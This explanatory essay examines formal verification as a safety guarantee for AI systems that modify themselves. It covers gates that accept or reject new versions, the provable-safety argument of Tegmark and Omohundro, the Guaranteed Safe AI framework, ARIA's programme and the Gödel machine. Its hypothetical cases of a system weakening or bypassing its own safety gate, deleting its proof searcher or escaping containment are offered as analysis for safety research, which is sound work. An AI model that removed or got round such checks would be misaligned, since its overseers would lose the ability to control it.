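# Provably safe AI and the limits of formal guarantees for systems that improve themselves

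## Formal guarantees and systems that change themselves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers describe the system mathematically, write down exactly what it must or must not do, and prove that every behaviour the description allows meets the requirement. A computer usually checks each line of the proof. The method has its strongest record in ordinary software and hardware. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program through which other programs use the hardware). Its proof against a formal specification gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

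Someone who installs such a kernel gets the program that the proof covers. This is becoming less certain for AI systems, which now help change themselves. They edit the software around them, produce data for their own further training, and write much of the code that their developers use to build the next model. Russell and colleagues already listed the verification of systems that modify or improve themselves, "possibly many times in succession", as a separate research problem. A proof about today's version covers only that version, which leaves open what else somebody would have to prove for the protection to last.

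### What a proof covers

Russell and colleagues give a verification theorem the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". The requirements ψ are the specification. The assumptions φ are the world model, the mathematical description of the surroundings, such as how fast water flows through a pipe or how long a brake takes to grip. The proof is a finite series of statements in which each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

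A proof can take years of ingenuity to find but can be checked mechanically. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe how current AI systems exploit this. A statistical model proposes candidate proofs, and a checker accepts or rejects each one within a number of steps bounded in advance. An accepted proof is correct no matter how the model found it. A proof supplied with a design is called a certificate, and a buyer or a regulator can check it without trusting whoever made it.

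People do have to trust the proof checker, the hardware it runs on, the specification and the world model, which together form the trusted base. An error in any of these can make a flawless proof worthless. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which proposes checking proofs while AI systems run, acknowledges that checking a step does not provide a legitimate specification or establish the step's premises about the environment.

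Testing takes less work than proof but establishes less. One bad run refutes a claim of safety, but no number of good runs establishes it, since the claim covers every input and every length of run. Only a derivation covers all of these cases. The notation in Kang and Kim's title expresses this asymmetry. "The program is safe" is a $\Pi_1$ statement, which is about all cases, whereas "a proof exists" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, which a single example can establish. Kang and Kim also require fixing the axioms and rules of inference before choosing the statement to prove. Otherwise anyone could pick axioms that imply the wanted conclusion, and every statement would count as assured. This condition becomes important once a system can alter its own rules.

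### A tank that must not overflow

A small example has all these parts. A tank holds 100 litres. At most 5 litres flow in per time step while the inlet is open, and none while it is shut. A controller reads the level at the start of each step and must shut the inlet whenever the level is above 95. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100.

Let $x_t$ be the level at step $t$. The proof uses induction over time, showing that the property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. At the start the tank is not overfull, so $x_0 \le 100$. Now suppose that $x_t \le 100$. If $x_t \le 95$, at most 5 litres come in, so $x_{t+1} \le 100$. If $x_t > 95$, the controller shuts the inlet and nothing comes in, so $x_{t+1} \le x_t \le 100$. These are the only cases, so the level stays at or below 100 at every step. A property that is true at the start and preserved by every permitted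 step is called an invariant.

A test can miss a mistake that a proof would expose. If a programmer typed 96 where the rule has 95, a test that started with an empty tank and the full inflow of 5 litres per step would pass every time. The level would rise in fives to 95, the controller would leave the inlet open, the level would reach 100, and the inlet would shut. But a tank that stood at 96 when a step began would go to 101. Anyone attempting the proof would have found the mistake, because the argument fails for levels above 95 and up to 96.

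The proof still depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the sensor reads 2 litres low, it shows 95 when the tank holds 97, and the controller then lets the level rise to 102. The proof also assumes that the valve closes at once and that no rain falls into the tank.

Programmers use invariants in the same way for loops, which may run any number of times. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) works with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and gives the example of a routine that finds where a number belongs in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. The invariant is that, at the start of each pass through the loop, every entry before that part is smaller than the number and every entry after it is larger. Once nothing is left to search, the number belongs at the boundary between the smaller and larger entries. Verus turns the program and its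 annotations into logical conditions, which automatic solvers check. This proof also assumes that the list has between 1 and 10,000 entries, in strictly ascending order.

### When the controller can be rewritten

Now let somebody, or the controller itself, replace the controller's program. Call the versions $C_0, C_1, C_2$ and so on. The proof above works for any controller that obeys the rule "shut the inlet above 95", so it covers $C_1$ if $C_1$ obeys that rule, and nothing known about $C_0$ guarantees that it does. Engineers could verify each new version by hand as it arrives. A guarantee that lasts needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, and it needs a second induction, over versions instead of time. Three things have to hold:

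1. The first version, $C_0$, obeys the rule.
2. The gate accepts a change only if the new version obeys the rule as well.
3. No accepted change removes, weakens or bypasses the gate.

Every version therefore obeys the rule, however many there are. The induction over time relied only on the controller obeying the rule, so it still holds when different versions are used as the controller at different steps.

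The argument fails without condition 3. Suppose that $C_1$ keeps the tank rule but replaces the gate with one that checks only how much electricity a new version uses. $C_1$ never lets the tank overflow, but its new gate lets in $C_2$, which shuts the inlet only above 98, and a tank at 97 goes to 102. The mistake was the change from $C_0$ to $C_1$, even though everything verified about the tank was still true at that point. The invariant over versions must therefore be that each version obeys the rule and changes only through the gate.

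The handover adds two conditions. A new version may take over a tank that already stands at 99, so its proof must cover every permitted starting level, not just an empty tank. Something must also control the inlet during the swap. If installation takes two steps and the valve stays open meanwhile, a tank at 93 reaches 103, even though both programs are correct.

Verifying one version of a system means proving that an existing program behaves safely. To show that safety will survive the next change, the proof must cover programs that nobody has written yet. It must show that any new version that passes the gate will be safe and will leave the gate in place, so it is mainly a proof about the gate.

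A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects a change that has it. The induction needs only soundness. A gate that rejected every proposal would be sound, but the controller would never improve. Less extreme gates also reject good changes. For example, a controller that leaves the inlet open up to 97 but limits the flow to 3 litres per step above 95 cannot overflow the tank. A gate that checks for the rule still rejects this controller because it breaks the rule as written. For unrestricted programs, undecidability theorems rule out a gate that is sound, complete and certain to reach a verdict.

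Gates that come with a proof exist in narrow settings. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes one for revisions to collections of mathematics written in Lean. A reviewer can lock the statement of a theorem. The gate accepts a revision only if the locked statement is unchanged, or if Lean's kernel, the core of its proof checker, confirms that the old and new forms are equal by definition. The paper sketches a proof that every lock holds in every accepted revision, barring the unlikely event of a hash collision, in which two different texts produce the same digital fingerprint. The gate always compares a revision with the locked statement, so small differences cannot pile up over many revisions. This setting is easier than the tank's in one respect, because a collection of theorems does not act and so cannot tamper with the gate.

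### Forms of self-modification

Self-modification occurs when a system changes its own code, weights, tools or goals, or is replaced by a system it has built. The resulting version is called the successor. Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which each version helps produce a more capable successor. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*).

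The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled boundary. At an event in October 2026, a working group that included Conitzer discussed the conditions for going ahead with it, and soon had to ask whether the term applies while humans still do some of the steps, supply the hardware or approve what the AI proposes. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, some companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Technical papers tend to focus on the mechanism. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), improvement is recursive "when the means of improving are themselves improved". By that definition, a model that repeatedly retrains itself qualifies only if it also improves the recipe it uses. *Self-Reference in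 Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar distinction taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, finds that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by whether the evaluator, the mechanism that determines what counts as better, stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended self-improvement also alters the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind. The induction over versions can still hold under open-ended self-improvement if a separate gate that checks only safety stays fixed, however often the system revises its measure of good performance. The induction fails if the system may also revise the safety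 gate.

How much a proof can do depends also on which part of the system changes. The most concrete case is program code. A language model acts through a harness, the prompts, tool definitions, memory and control code that turn it into an agent, and an agent can edit all of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), picks an agent from an archive and modifies its code, and an evaluation decides whether the child enters the archive. Its versions form a tree instead of a chain, which makes no difference to the induction, since each child has one parent. (The name alludes to the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The Darwin version relies on tests.)

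The kind of program verification used for the tank applies directly to such edits. Code has an exact meaning, so one can prove that no path through the new code leaves the inlet open above 95 or overwrites the gate. But harness code calls a model whose answers nobody can predict, so the proof has to hold for every answer the model might give. That is feasible for a limit that the code itself enforces, such as a permission check, but it doesn't show that the model's judgement is good. Changes to the code around a fixed model can also matter a great deal. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as frozen weights plus changeable code, and warns that frozen weights are not sufficient evidence that the system's range of capabilities is fixed.

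Retraining changes the weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's output. Usually the model influences only the training data, and an ordinary training procedure adjusts the weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) goes further by having the model write a program that edits the weights directly. The system accepts an edit only if it passes a fixed external check on problems that the model never sees. This is a sensible precaution against drift, but it tests only some cases. A proof would have to be about the function that the weights compute. For a small network controlling the tank, engineers would have to prove that the output is "shut" for every reading above 95, and prove it again after each retraining, because the old proof may fail once the weights change. For a general-purpose language model, it is already difficult to specify which outputs count as safe for which inputs.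 Engineers can also leave the network unverified and put a small verified device between it and the valve. The device shuts the inlet above 95 whatever the network outputs, and the proof about the device still holds after retraining as long as the network cannot bypass it.

A new tool can make the proof's world model wrong even if the program stays the same. Suppose the controller keeps the same program but acquires a stronger pump, which delivers 8 litres per step. It still shuts the inlet only above 95, so a tank at 95 goes to 103. The old proof remains mathematically valid, but its assumption that at most 5 litres flow in per step is now false. A gate that checks only the program would miss this. To catch it, the gate would have to compare each new ability with the proof's assumptions. For an agent that gains a web browser or a bank account, somebody must first model what those make possible.

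A successor built from scratch may share neither code nor weights with the system that built it. Conitzer tried this on a small scale as an ordinary user. He asked an AI system, in one high-level prompt, to train as large a language model as it could. The system carried out every step without help, though the resulting model was far weaker than the system itself. When a successor is built from scratch, only the specification and perhaps the world model carry over from the old proof. Either people must verify the successor from the beginning, or the successor must come with a certificate that the existing gate can check. With a certificate, the checker can stay small and unchanged however capable the builder becomes. By condition 3, the certificate must cover the successor's behaviour and also show that whatever the successor builds will pass through the gate.

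### How much AI research AI now does

By mid-2026, AI was already doing part of the work of building its next versions, although people still chose the goals. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity.

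In September, Anthropic followed with figures for research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Fortune explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. Reuters (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and ran no measured part of it fully autonomously. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share Claude led was under 1% in February. It also describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, Claude investigated how far AI carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the level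 of automation. Because Claude models graded Claude's share, there is reason to take the steep rise more seriously than the exact percentage.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from inside between August and October. Globaia summarises its findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Most of that came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace these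 estimates.

Review by people and by other models serves as the gate for this code. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they can merge. In a retrospective check of old changes, the company found that such a review would have stopped about a third of the bugs that led to incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. That is useful, because the company's engineers had missed these bugs, but a gate that lets through the other two thirds is far from sound. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows.

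## The argument that AI must be provably safe

An automated review that catches a third of the serious bugs is useful as long as nobody is hunting for the rest. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, ask what protection people would need if a hostile AI were hunting for them. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking, and their subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument has four premises:

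1. An AI far more capable than people will find any flaw in the systems that protect them, and a malicious AI, or one in malicious hands, will exploit it.
2. Only a proof can show that a whole class of flaws is absent.
3. People can check a proof cheaply, even if an AI they do not trust found it.
4. AI will soon make proofs cheap to find.

Premises 1 and 2 make proof necessary, while premises 3 and 4 make it affordable.

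### How well the premises hold up

Past security failures support premise 1. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it. An attacker can also target the hardware that a correct program runs on. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until nearby bits flip, which can expose cryptographic keys.

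Still, a flaw can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, if a lock opens to a random 40-digit code, a stranger could guess the code, so nobody can prove that a stranger will never get in. But a stranger who tried a billion codes a second would need more than $10^{23}$ years on average, and one can prove that $n$ guesses succeed with probability at most $n/10^{40}$. That bound is enough for any practical purpose, and Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of such bounds among their research challenges. So even against a very capable adversary, safety doesn't always require a proof that harm is impossible.

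Tegmark and Omohundro support premise 2 with Gödel's completeness theorem, going beyond the usual point that testing covers only some cases. The theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard language for mathematical axioms. It guarantees that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, it can be proved from them. Since even the largest computer has only finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

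This is right for a finite machine in fully described surroundings, and it doesn't really depend on Gödel. One could list every state the machine can reach and check each one, and a complete list with no violations would be a proof. But the list can be extremely long, since a memory of just 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safe system may therefore have no proof that anyone could write down, and a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

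Omohundro answers that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. That is a good answer, but it turns the premise into a strict rule about what people may build. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of large neural networks are too messy for easy verification, so they expect powerful deployed programs to consist of ordinary code. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would extract and rewrite them as code that comes with a proof.

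Tegmark described a small success of this kind in his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023). A neural network learned to add binary numbers, and an automated tool analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The example shows that the approach can work, but addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification, while most of what people want from a general-purpose AI has neither.

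Premise 3 is the most secure of the four. A proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, can be written in about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The rest of the trusted base takes more work. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about chips and tamper detection, and they leave the specification to humans with AI assistance. They propose starting with requirements they consider easy to specify, such as "nobody gets into this computer without valid credentials", before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct".

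The forecast in premise 4 has held up well. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system from Meta that proved 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of research mathematics. But according to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), AI agents can also write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and the ability to verify it has not kept pace. Even if each proof takes less work, the share of the world's code that has been proven correct could fall.

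### Whether it is the only path

The premises support the conclusion that certainty against an adversary of unlimited skill requires a proof, which is narrower than the conclusion in the subtitle. For such a proof to ensure that people control AGI, the specification also has to capture what matters, the world model has to be accurate, and the rules have to apply to everybody.

Tegmark and Omohundro openly accept the last of these. Under their plan, every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to build it to run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. They compare this with drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AGI to design and release a virus. Provable safeguards could stop them at every stage, because the design software, the data-centre chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each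 need a proof before operating. The safeguards overlap, so one failure need not be fatal. But each needs its own specification, and none of them would cover a laboratory with older equipment.

The plan also has a problem at the start, because the neural networks meant to discover the algorithms must be trained and run before any proof about the resulting code exists. Hardware that refused all unproved code would rule this out, but an exemption for training would let the most capable unverified systems run. The solution would be to prove that nothing can leave the training run except code that has passed the checker. That proof would be about the container, and it would have to hold against whatever was being trained inside.

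People have also made things much safer without certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Tegmark and Omohundro could fairly reply that a bridge has no intelligent enemy. If that is why AI needs proof, the need depends on how likely a hostile and far more capable AI is, and making one less likely is another way to reduce the risk. Tegmark and Omohundro consider current work on aligning AI with human preferences valuable but inadequate, partly because anyone can alter an open model to remove its safeguards.

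Their wording in the body of the paper is often more careful than the subtitle. They write that provable safety "may be the only guaranteed solution". Eight months later, both men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 15 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a portfolio of methods, including testing, and allows that its approach "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Another route might be to extract an understandable decision procedure from a neural network and prove things about it directly.

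Some of the people most worried about AI reject the demand for provable safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the prover might be wrong about how the real world works. Instead of asking for proof, they argue in the book that nobody should build superintelligent AI under present conditions.

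### Three meanings of "provably safe"

Much of this disagreement comes from people proving, or doubting, different things. For the tank that must not overflow, engineers could prove that the controller always shuts the inlet when the tank holds more than 95 litres. They could instead leave the controller unverified and check each command before it reaches the valve. Or they could prove that no outsider can send the valve a command. All three are forms of provable safety. For AI, they correspond to claims about the system's behaviour, its outputs and its surroundings.

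The most ambitious claim is about behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already rejected a similar claim in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would stay close to its initial goal, except for a fictitious design that would need an infeasible amount of computation. He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised.

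Checking outputs is much less demanding. The AI itself can be inscrutable, but a plan or program that it produces takes effect only after a verifier has approved it. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a core feature of their approach. Omohundro described the same arrangement in a 2024 online discussion, saying that "we don't need to understand or constrain a complex AI" while it works out a solution. In his description, the AI must provide a program or control policy with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, and if it cannot, it should not act in a dangerous setting. This method suits commands to a valve or a power grid much better than advice to a person, because the harm from advice depends on what the person does next.

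Another participant in that discussion asked Omohundro whether he really meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He answered with the claim about surroundings: "I'm focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks." He wants software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. The proofs would show that adversaries "in a specified class" cannot break stated safety criteria. Similar protection for the chips that run AI would let people set hard limits on its computing power and its ability to copy itself. This approach doesn't require knowing the AI's goals, but it doesn't prevent harm through routes that nobody has secured.

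One can try to prove quite different things about a DNA synthesiser. One is that it never makes a sequence outside an approved list, which is a claim about software, hardware and locks. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Showing that the synthesiser can be secured does not show that anyone can predict what a new virus will do.

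### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues set out to define what the various proposals have in common. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) describes the result as a broader family that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's strategy. A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components: a world model, a specification (ideally the result of collective deliberation about acceptable risk) and a verifier, which supplies evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This evidence may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases.

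Each component has its own scale, graded by how much safety an approach would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model; assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds |
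| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks define some of the terms | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier shows how much of the system's range remains unchecked after a finite search. A level 9 verifier guarantees that, relative to the world model, the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated figure. A high grade on one scale cannot make up for a low grade on another. If the world model is at level 1, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, even a level 9 proof may establish little about the world beyond the simulator.

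The framework does not require anyone to predict everything. The proof about the tank assumed only that at most 5 litres would flow in per step. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly, by defining a set of things people might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A wider set makes the assumption safer but the proof harder. Doubt about the model can be expressed as a probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over a thousand steps is only about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want monitors that check for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller that can take over.

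Critics doubt that anything as complicated as a society or a human body can be modelled adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be a grave danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI exists, the world can be modelled well enough. This reply is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan that might.

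Proponents of provably safe AI also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, objects that the scheme has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Both sides agree that the assumptions remain. Writing them down helps when outsiders can judge them, as with the closing time of a valve, but it helps much less when the model is a million lines of machine-written code about an economy.

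### What happens when the AI improves itself

Parts of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan bear on recursive self-improvement, though they do not discuss it by name. An AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker", which protects one part of the gate from the systems that have to pass through it. They also propose provable meta-contracts, which govern how other machine-enforced rules may change, for instance by requiring a vote before any amendment. Such a proof can establish that every amendment followed the procedure, but not that the tank stays below 100 litres afterwards, because a properly conducted vote could raise the inlet's cut-off from 95 to 98. For safety to last, the meta-contract would have to meet the same conditions as any other gate.

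Dalrymple and colleagues' approach does not depend on how an AI was created, so the same verifier could check a successor written by another AI. They expect this to take relatively little effort once the specification and the tools exist. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This works if the system changes only at the end of each period. If a system is certified until Friday but rewrites itself on Tuesday, the proof does not cover the version that runs for the last three days. For a household robot that learns continuously, which is one of their examples, a proof about the robot's own decision-making would be out of date almost at once.

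Self-modification therefore affects the three kinds of provable safety very differently. A proof about an AI's behaviour has to be redone for each new version, while an output check, like the device on the tank's valve, still works as long as the AI cannot alter or bypass it. But if the output is a successor AI, the specification has to define a safe successor, which again requires proving how an AI will behave. Proofs about infrastructure hold as long as the improved AI stays within the class of adversaries they cover. A more capable version might fall outside that class by finding a physical attack that nobody had modelled. Omohundro thinks physics leaves little room for surprises, since known laws predict every experiment at energies below $10^{11}$ electronvolts and away from objects such as black holes. But Rowhammer exploited an effect that the chip's digital model left out, and it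 required no new physics.

Omohundro hopes that provable infrastructure will eventually put absolute limits on "uncontrolled self-improvement", total computing power and much else. He describes this as a possible end state and says that everything depends on how humanity gets there.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build such a system ran into that difficulty. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, David Dalrymple, the lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, directed it at first. Under the original thesis of early 2024, the programme would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through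 verifiable "gatekeepers", the output-checking form of provable safety.

In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning skills that the gatekeeper workflow needed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the required skills would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that the selection would more likely than not end with no successful team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. The programme moved the £18 million earmarked for this work to an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof.

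ARIA also changed the planned demonstrations, dropping a second round of funding for applications in physical systems and moving its main focus to cybersecurity. It explained that the programme had relied on the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considered false. The gatekeeper idea depends on that hypothesis because a gatekeeper can protect people only from a model that they must reach through it, not from a copy that someone has downloaded.

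Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now aims at "societal resilience", meaning systems that can withstand attack whatever AI the attacker uses. One precedent is an earlier American military research programme, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The effort needed to prove a system correct grew steeply with its size, and Ammann hopes AI will now change this. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

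ARIA's experience supports premise 4, that AI would become good at proofs, but the universal adoption that "the only path" depends on is now a more distant prospect. The programme has moved from checking what AI produces to securing what AI might attack, which Omohundro's clarification also emphasises. Dalrymple also wants AI companies to train their next models on the toolkit's problems, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, and he wants AI systems to be able to extend the toolkit themselves. Ammann lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes much more capable, because the amount of help the programme can safely take from AI depends on the answer. A verified firewall could protect a waterworks from next year's models as well as this year's if the proof covers their attacks, but it does not influence what those models will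 be like.

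## Allowing a change only after proving it: the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine moves the search for proofs inside the AI. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had been writing about self-improving programs since 1987, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems rely on formulas that refer to themselves.

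### From axioms to a switch

The machine runs on a computer with a lifetime of $T$ time steps. Its initial software has two parts that run in parallel. A problem solver deals with the environment, perhaps badly, and a proof searcher looks for ways to improve the software. A utility function $u$ defines what counts as better. It is usually the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

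$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The machine does not need to be given $\mu$, as long as it has a set of candidate distributions that includes $\mu$.

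Every proof starts from axioms stored in the software. Besides standard arithmetic and probability theory, they describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it reacts
- the utility function, including rewards and the cost of computing
- the machine's own initial code, bit by bit

The last item requires the code to contain a description of itself. This is possible, though it looks circular, because some programs can print their own text.

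The searcher runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each tries to write a proof using a few special instructions. These include one that adds an axiom, one that applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and one that turns the current content of part of the memory into a theorem, so that proofs can use observations. Schmidhuber designed the instructions to allow no invalid steps, which makes checking a finished proof trivial.

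The searcher is looking for one kind of result, the target theorem. It concerns a candidate program that a proof technique has written, and a single bit of memory, the switch bit, that decides whether the candidate runs:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ sets the switch bit to the given value and leaves the rest of the memory at time $t_1$ unchanged. The theorem therefore means that handing control to the candidate at $t_1$ gives more expected utility than continuing to search. $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. Once a technique has proved the theorem, a checking routine confirms that enough time remains, sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and starts the candidate. The candidate can then overwrite the problem solver, the axioms and the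 proof searcher.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another later. This holds for any utility function that can be written formally, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof rests on the fact that the alternative to switching is to keep searching, and the value of doing so already includes every better program the search would find.

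Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Switching to a candidate program that earns 2 per step but stops searching would yield 2,000. If 100 more steps of search would find a program that earns 3 per step, waiting would yield 100 + 2,700 = 2,800, so the target theorem for the candidate would be false. If the search needed 600 more steps, waiting would yield only 600 + 1,200 = 1,800, and the machine should switch at once.

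The machine therefore doesn't simply adopt the first improvement it finds. But a rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what this machine would otherwise achieve, given its axioms, its searcher and its remaining time. A programmer might know a far better program that the searcher would never find. The comparison is also hard to prove, because if the machine doesn't make the rewrite now, it may make others later based on later proofs, and how far a system can trust those proofs in advance is an open question.

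Critics asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He replied that the first proof already covers later rewrites, because the utility function counts everything that happens until the end of the machine's life, including their effects. Unlike the tank controller, whose gate no accepted change could remove, a Gödel machine may delete its gate, the proof searcher, if it can prove that doing so would increase its utility. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task in which the machine gets the most utility by repeating one simple action as fast as possible.

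### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The axioms must be true as well as consistent. If the tank's pump delivers more than the maximum of 5 litres per step assumed in an axiom, the machine could adopt a controller that overflows the tank.

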